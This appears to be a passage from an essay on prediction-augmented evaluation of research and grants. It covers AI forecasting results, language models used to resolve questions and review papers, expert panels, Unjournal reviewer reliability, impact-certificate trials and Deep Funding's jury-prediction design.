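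Gooen expected programs to learn the task from human forecasters, but general-purpose language models have largely skipped that step. The best systems built on them now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest, since it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute had listed the same caveat.

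A newer contest avoids that difficulty by giving people and programs the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an organiser should choose programs by their records before averaging their forecasts.

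A judge's verdict could be easier for a program to predict than a world event, because it depends mainly on a document the program can read in full, not on surprises such as elections or wars. It could also be harder, because the program must estimate what this particular judge values and how much she is likely to discover in the time she has. The program may have only a few dozen of her past verdicts to learn from.

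A program predicting what Samantha will think of an obscure paper also has no market price to copy, because nobody is trading on that question. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and include the current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entrants and found none that had reliably beaten the price they were shown. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still have to learn how far the programs' success carries over to less traditional questions. About a year earlier, the programs had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

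If programs can predict a judge even moderately well, they greatly change the cost of forecasting. Human forecasters need larger prizes as the audit rate falls, but an organiser who runs a program herself pays for computing instead of prizes. Her cost of forecasting another paper does not depend on how many papers the judge reads. Most of the remaining budget can then go to the judge. Gooen suspected in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that organisers could spend sparingly on evaluation. With cheap forecasts they have less need to economise, and the money may be best spent on a few more hours of the judge's time.

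The organiser can also test programs on audits that the judge has already finished, as long as the programs have not seen her verdicts. If she publishes them, later language models may have been trained on them, so the organiser should keep some private or use new ones. Testing many versions and picking the best also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose an organiser tests 50 equally good prompts on the same ten audits, and chance shifts each prompt's average error by about 0.3 points. If these shifts are independent, the best prompt will look about 0.7 points better than it is. The organiser should choose the prompt on one set of audits and measure its accuracy on another.

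### Programs as judges

Some developers go further and use a program to decide the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models with internet access to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and then to determine the answers. Three copies of one model researched each question. A different model also answered the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

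The researchers then had an expert forecaster check 100 randomly chosen questions. The expert found four errors, and the researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The checks took 13 minutes each, or about 22 hours in all. Checking every question would have taken about 325 hours. This is close to Gooen's design with 7% of questions audited, and it worked well, though the questions had factual answers that a careful person could usually look up.

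The audit also suggested that the system cancelled too few questions, a weakness that the models' agreement had hidden. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions were unanswerable and should be cancelled. At that rate the full set would contain about 45, but the system cancelled only five. The three copies would have cancelled none, because they tended to trust search results without checking whether the source met the question's rules. FutureSearch, the company where the researchers work, also found that programs struggle to establish that an event did not happen, especially an obscure one.

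In December 2025, Gooen released RoastMyPost, a QURI tool that uses language models to check documents. *Announcing RoastMyPost* describes separate checks for factual errors, fallacies, doubtful forecasts, bad arithmetic and broken links, as well as an evaluator that gives a document a numerical score. He warned that it raised a significant number of false alarms. He thought it suitable for flagging problems for a person to review, but too unreliable for deciding what to publish.

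Users' experiences support this. One said the tool had labelled his main thesis false and cited the arguments he was disputing. Another looked through many of its flags and found almost none that warranted a change. A third, in the discussion of *Announcing RoastMyPost* on another forum, said the tool had found two real mistakes in his post but had also repeatedly flagged his introduction as unsupported, presumably because it processed the text in pieces and did not have access to the second half. A user who works with the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, found the tool useful for considering both papers and their evaluations.

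RoastMyPost is not a prediction-augmented system, because it does not try to predict a particular person's verdict. An organiser could turn it into one by having a trusted reviewer rate a random sample of its flags and scores. QURI is unlikely to do this itself. In June 2026 Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would stop new research and software development and he was joining Google DeepMind. QURI will keep RoastMyPost running but is closing Foretold, which had not worked for some time.

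A program's verdicts can also vary with details that should not matter. In *Opinion fuzzing*, Gooen notes that small changes to a prompt can produce surprisingly different answers, and that the same model can give different answers even to an identical prompt. He proposes asking many models the same question with different wordings and from different simulated perspectives, then looking at the spread of answers. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* similarly argues for treating language models as random processes whose judgments need statistical error estimates. Such sampling can show how stable a score is but not whether the trusted judge would agree with it, because models can share a mistake, as the three copies did with unanswerable questions.

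People still need to audit a model that scores everything, because ten thousand scores may look precise and still all be a point too high, and only the judge's own verdicts can reveal this. The audits also have to continue. Once authors know that a model rates their papers, they can write to raise their scores, and a model that matched the judge's verdicts last year may not match them on the new papers. Earlier audits also stop measuring the model's accuracy once someone replaces the model or changes its prompt.

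a16z crypto, an investment firm, describes a proposal to prevent such changes in prediction markets by fixing the exact model and prompt before trading starts. Traders could then inspect the judge in advance. But anyone could also run the same model and see roughly what it would decide, so for a finished research paper there would be little left to forecast. If people are content with the model's verdict, they can simply ask it about every paper.

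## Choosing a judge for research projects and grants

A funder who wants more than a model's verdict has to choose a human judge. The judge needs to be consistent, because if she would score the same project differently next month, forecasters cannot predict the difference. Her scores also need to reflect a project's worth, or there is little point in predicting them. Most attempts to find a good judge for research came from Nuño Sempere, who ran the small experiment on Foretold in 2020 and later worked at QURI.

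### Upvotes

The cheapest judges are the readers who vote on posts. In *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*, Sempere described his experiment as an example of Gooen's general idea. He listed 20 small projects he could carry out, and ten forecasters predicted how many upvotes each would get on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, a related forum. He completed eight projects and published five.

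| Project | Mean forecast | Upvotes after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Further thoughts on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit | 56 | 31 |
| Time needed to reach long-term technological goals | 51 | 49 |
| Accountability in international supply chains | 40 | 22 |
| Literature that influenced the world | 42 | 20 |
| Review of two books on surveys | 42 | 27 |

The forecasts were too high for all five projects, by 55% on average, but the two projects with the highest forecasts also got the most upvotes. A random guess would pick the top two one time in ten. This modest success depends on how Sempere scored the second project, for which he wrote two posts. They got 20 and 49 upvotes, and he counted the 49. If he had counted the 20, the project would have tied for last place.

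The optimism came partly from Sempere's starting forecast, which drew on the upvotes for his earlier posts. He had written those posts because he expected them to be especially valuable. He also made forecasts from several imaginary points of view, and a pessimistic one called the Bent Cynic beat every participant.

Sempere chose five of the 20 projects mainly to learn whether forecasters could predict value, but he also considered their comments, possible harms and his own taste, so the five were not a random sample. One participant entered high forecasts for the projects they wanted him to do. Proposals are also harder to audit than finished papers, because someone has to carry out the project first. Carrying out the projects took Sempere longer than designing the experiment or making forecasts.

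Sempere came to doubt that upvotes, though easy to check, measure value well. He posted the supply-chain piece on April Fools' Day and readers didn't take it very seriously, although he thought the cause could use many millions of dollars a year. His own ratings of 25 random forum posts had a correlation of about 0.52 with their upvotes. He concluded that forecasters should predict the scores that more than one judge would give using a rubric, a fixed list of criteria.

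### One person with a rubric

Sempere, acting as the only judge, tried a rubric on everything Gooen had posted on the same two forums. He estimated each post's value by intuition, scored it from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and then combined the two results. His unit was the "quality-adjusted research paper", or Q. The scale ran from a thousandth of a Q to 1,000 Q in tenfold steps, and he considered one item at each step worth about ten at the step below. He found it easier to compare each post with fixed points on this scale than with every other post.

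Sempere tried several formulas for combining the criteria and kept one whose results roughly matched what he already thought, so the rubric was not much of an independent check on his intuition. He still expected the two to make different errors, which would make the combination more accurate than either alone.

Sempere estimated that Guesstimate was worth 10 to 100 Q or more, which outweighed everything else combined. Without it, Foretold would have outweighed the rest. He reached the Guesstimate figure by multiplying the number of models built with it, more than 17,000, by a guess at their average value, so his conclusion depends heavily on that guess. The posts that first outlined Guesstimate had received few upvotes, so readers' votes would have missed the item he ranked most valuable.

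Gooen, who advised Sempere on this work, warned that rubrics can look much more authoritative than they are. Sempere had estimated most things by intuition and not interviewed users. Gooen also expected the scores to be too generous. Evaluators may worry that people they mark down will hold a grudge, and those who understand a kind of work best tend to like it. None of Gooen's projects got a negative score, though he was sure at least one deserved it. He said he would have paid about $1,000 for the report, and at least $10,000 if he could be sure it was "fairly correct".

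*Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (Sempere, 2021) estimates the value of ten prize-winning posts. Its ranges span several orders of magnitude. Sempere thought them useful for comparing projects but advised readers not to take them too seriously.

### Panels of experts

Averaging several people's ratings should remove some of the noise. QURI's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* describes a test of this in March 2022. Six researchers, including Gooen, each spent an hour or two comparing 15 works, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

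The researchers ranked the works similarly but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he rated the top work about 126,000 times as valuable as the bottom one. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion.

They also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged one work to be worth twice as much as a second, the second 100 times as much as a third, and the third twice as much as a fourth. Those ratios imply that the first is worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times.

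Sempere had planned to treat the panel's average as a best guess at the truth. Forecasters could then predict how the panel would value new projects, and funders could pay accordingly. After seeing the results, he decided to find better ways to question raters and combine their answers before building a forecasting system.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the data and came away more impressed. He assumed that each answer is the ratio of two underlying values, multiplied by a random error:

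log(stated ratio) = β_i − β_j + σε

Here β_i is the logarithm of the value the rater places on work i, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ measures the rater's inconsistency. For five of the six raters, σ was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's σ was 2.22, but it fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four outlying answers.

On this model, Yagudin's contradiction is unsurprising. The gap between 400 and 33 combines the errors in four answers, and with his σ of 0.87, one standard deviation would be a factor of 5.7. His gap was a factor of 12, or about 1.4 standard deviations. Asking more questions would average out much of this noise. Moss advised raters not to try to be consistent, because their answers would then depend on the order of the questions.

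Disagreement between raters is a harder problem. Moss measured their agreement at 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but the items included some as far apart as Shannon's paper and a forum comment, which are easy to rank. Funders usually have to choose between more similar things. Even the combined estimate for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference work, a paper on how measures fail when people treat them as targets. Moss suggested that some raters had considered how soon someone else would have invented information theory, while others had not. Better instructions could make raters consistent on this point.

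In 2023, QURI argued for storing values as ratios instead of converting everything to one unit. For example, giving an average person $1 might be worth 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and giving them $5 might be worth 0.005 to 500. Someone who saw only these ranges might think there was a one-in-three chance that the $1 was worth more. Comparing the two gifts directly avoids this mistake. Also, people who disagree about whether climate change matters more than nuclear war may still agree on the relative value of two climate projects. However, QURI expected that scoring forecasts of such ratios would require a panel's subjective judgments, so a good judge would still be necessary.

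For the second panel, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked six people to value nine grants that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had made four years earlier. They valued the grants once with the comparison app and once with a tree of estimates, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. In many cases, a person's 90% ranges from the two methods did not overlap for the same grant.

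About a month later, most of the participants discussed the grants for an hour, and then the group gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. For one grant, the narrowest of the six ranges was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100. All six ranges included 48 to 54.

Sempere considered this convergence weak evidence of accuracy. People who share what they know should move closer to the truth, but social pressure can also make them agree. Wide ranges can overlap even when people disagree, and a range from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any other. Sempere had also changed the method by having participants divide about 100 points among the grants instead of comparing pairs, which may have brought their answers closer together.

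He suggested asking a separate group to value the same grants. This would be the most useful test for a prediction-augmented system. If two panels reach similar verdicts after separate discussions, forecasters can predict those verdicts from the grants themselves. Otherwise, they have to predict which panelists will persuade the others. Van Nostrand had shown that her judgments were consistent a week later, but Sempere's panel had no such check.

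For important decisions, Sempere preferred to spell out how a grant might help and estimate each step. He tried this on an Oxford group that studies AI governance, using guesses about who would build advanced AI, when, and how much the group would improve the outcome. He first estimated that the group reduced existential risk by 0.081 percentage points. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and revised one of them, the estimate rose to 0.52. The estimate is not stable, but other people can check the steps. His first set of guesses multiplies to 0.16, not 0.081, because he seems to have included an extra factor of 50%.

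The panel exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere guessed that funders in effective altruism make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and calculated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could rate them all this way. If rating takes that little staff time, a funder can have the panel rate every grant and doesn't need forecasters.

Sampling makes more sense if the judge needs much longer to reach a good verdict. At Gooen's 40 hours per item, auditing a tenth of those grants would take 1,200 to 4,000 hours, which is also about half to two person-years. For similar staff costs, a funder could therefore get a quick rating of every grant, or a thorough audit of one in ten and forecasts for the rest. The second option is better only if the extra hours make the verdicts much more reliable, which Sempere's experiments did not test.

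### Paid reviewers

The Unjournal has better evidence on reliability, because it pays experts to read whole papers and score them on the same rubric. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, analysed 95 evaluations of 49 papers. He measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.52 for overall quality and 0.54 for methods, but only 0.19 for how far a paper advances knowledge and practice, which many funders would care about most.

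Larger panels are more reliable. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of about kα/(1 + (k − 1)α), where α is the agreement between individual reviewers. For overall quality, two reviewers reach 0.68 and four pass 0.8, a level Reinstein describes as strong. Reaching that level for advancing knowledge would take 17 reviewers.

These figures also imply a limit on predicting a single reviewer. Even if a forecaster knew the average score that all suitable reviewers would give each paper, their predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.72 with one reviewer's overall scores. An organiser can make the verdicts easier to predict by adding reviewers to each audit, but must then pay for more reviews or audit fewer papers.

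The Unjournal also asks its reviewers to predict which tier of journal will publish each paper. Journals could therefore serve as the judge at no cost to the organiser, although they can be slow to decide and may reward different things than a funder would.

Language models can already score papers about as well as an additional human reviewer. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the Unjournal's rubric and 60 papers, with a single prompt for each paper. On overall quality, the model's ranking agreed with the human reviewers' rankings at least as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. This task is closer to Gooen's proposal than predicting the results of studies, though the model gave its own assessment rather than predicting particular reviewers' assessments. The model may also have seen some of the Unjournal's published evaluations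 in training, so future evaluations will allow a cleaner test.

The model's scores clustered too closely around the middle, and it missed some concerns that the experts raised. An organiser could use audits to learn how far to stretch the scores. Stretching them would help with the clustering but would not reveal a flaw, or a rare strength, that the model had missed.

### Retrospective prizes

With certificates of impact, a funder pays for a project after seeing how it went. Scott Alexander gives an example on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in which he declines to fund a $50,000 campaign for an animal rights law in Norway because he doubts it will succeed. Two investors pay $25,000 each and receive certificates. The law passes, and an animal charity decides it would have paid $75,000 for such a result. The charity buys the certificates for that amount, and each investor makes a profit of $12,500.

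The investors are in effect forecasters, and the final buyer is their judge. In 2018 Gooen guessed that his own system could be more efficient, but he wanted to see both tested first. *Prize*, a call for good examples of evaluations, pointed out that buyers of certificates still need a way to decide what a project was worth, so certificates do not solve the problem of judging.

Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold ran a trial in 2023. Investors funded 18 projects, most of them related to forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten, five judges including Alexander put a dollar value on each project six months later, and the median set its price. At those prices, only one project made money for its investors, a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its investor had paid $300 and received $7,500. The organisers then raised their offers for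 two other projects they especially liked. Investors had spent $33,220 on work that the judges valued at between $21,125 and $31,125.

The course shows how imprecise such values are. Alexander could justify a price of $100,000 by estimating how many students would go on to donate or do useful work, but most of the judges chose between $5,000 and $10,000.

The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's project to build a market in impact certificates for Indian journalism. The median recommendation was $1,000, but Marcus Abramovitch recommended $50,000 because he saw a 5–10% chance that the project would be worth more than $1 million. If the organisers had used the mean, the price would have been at least $10,000. Using the median limits the influence of one eccentric judge, but also that of a judge who is right about a long shot. Forecasters paid to predict the median will learn to undervalue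 long shots too.

The project was also unfinished, so the judges had to guess about its future, as the investors had. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later, depending on how the project turned out. An organiser who wants verdicts based on results has to wait for those results, which also delays forecasters' pay.

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, partly because the judges disagreed with many of the investors' choices. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidising markets on Polymarket, which the judges did not consider especially useful. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that $7,400 of this came from a relative of the project's founder, so the investment is poor evidence of what outside investors thought the judges wanted.

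Another commenter suggested that judges publish their first impressions of each project, so that investors would have to guess less about their tastes. Alexander replied that with 500 applications this would take longer than judging them the usual way. Repeated audits might take less work, since they would give investors earlier verdicts to study, which the new panel in this trial did not have.

Alexander hoped a larger market would have many buyers, so investors would depend less on any one panel. The 2024 round had five potential buyers, and Manifund, the site that ran it, lists 86 projects. Investors in that round could put their proceeds only toward other charitable projects.

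### Grant programmes that predict a jury

The closest match to Gooen's design in grantmaking is Deep Funding, which divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on. Contestants submit models that give each project a weight. A jury then compares a random selection of projects, and the models that best match its judgments determine how to divide the money. The programme aims to assign 15,000 weights. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* announced a $30,000 prize pool for the 2025 contest.

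Collecting enough good judgments has been difficult. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, the first phase produced about 650 comparisons, and the organisers then built a new interface for jurors and ran into problems with incentives. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant in the following round expected noisy results because there was little public data and jurors sometimes disagreed.

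The new system also includes an AI model that helps jurors vote. This may save them time, but it creates the same risk as showing Van Nostrand the forecasters' evidence. If jurors rely on the model's suggestions, a contestant can do well by submitting something similar, even if the suggestions are wrong.

Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test in which a research funder at Stanford had its reviewers make their early judgments without the AI reports. Staff ran their selection process as usual, then showed the reports to the main decision makers before the final shortlist was settled. The reports matched many of the staff's assessments and included points about borderline proposals that the reviewers had not flagged. This is closer to amplification than to scaling, since the AI gave the decision makers more to consider but did not replace the reviewers'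 screening.
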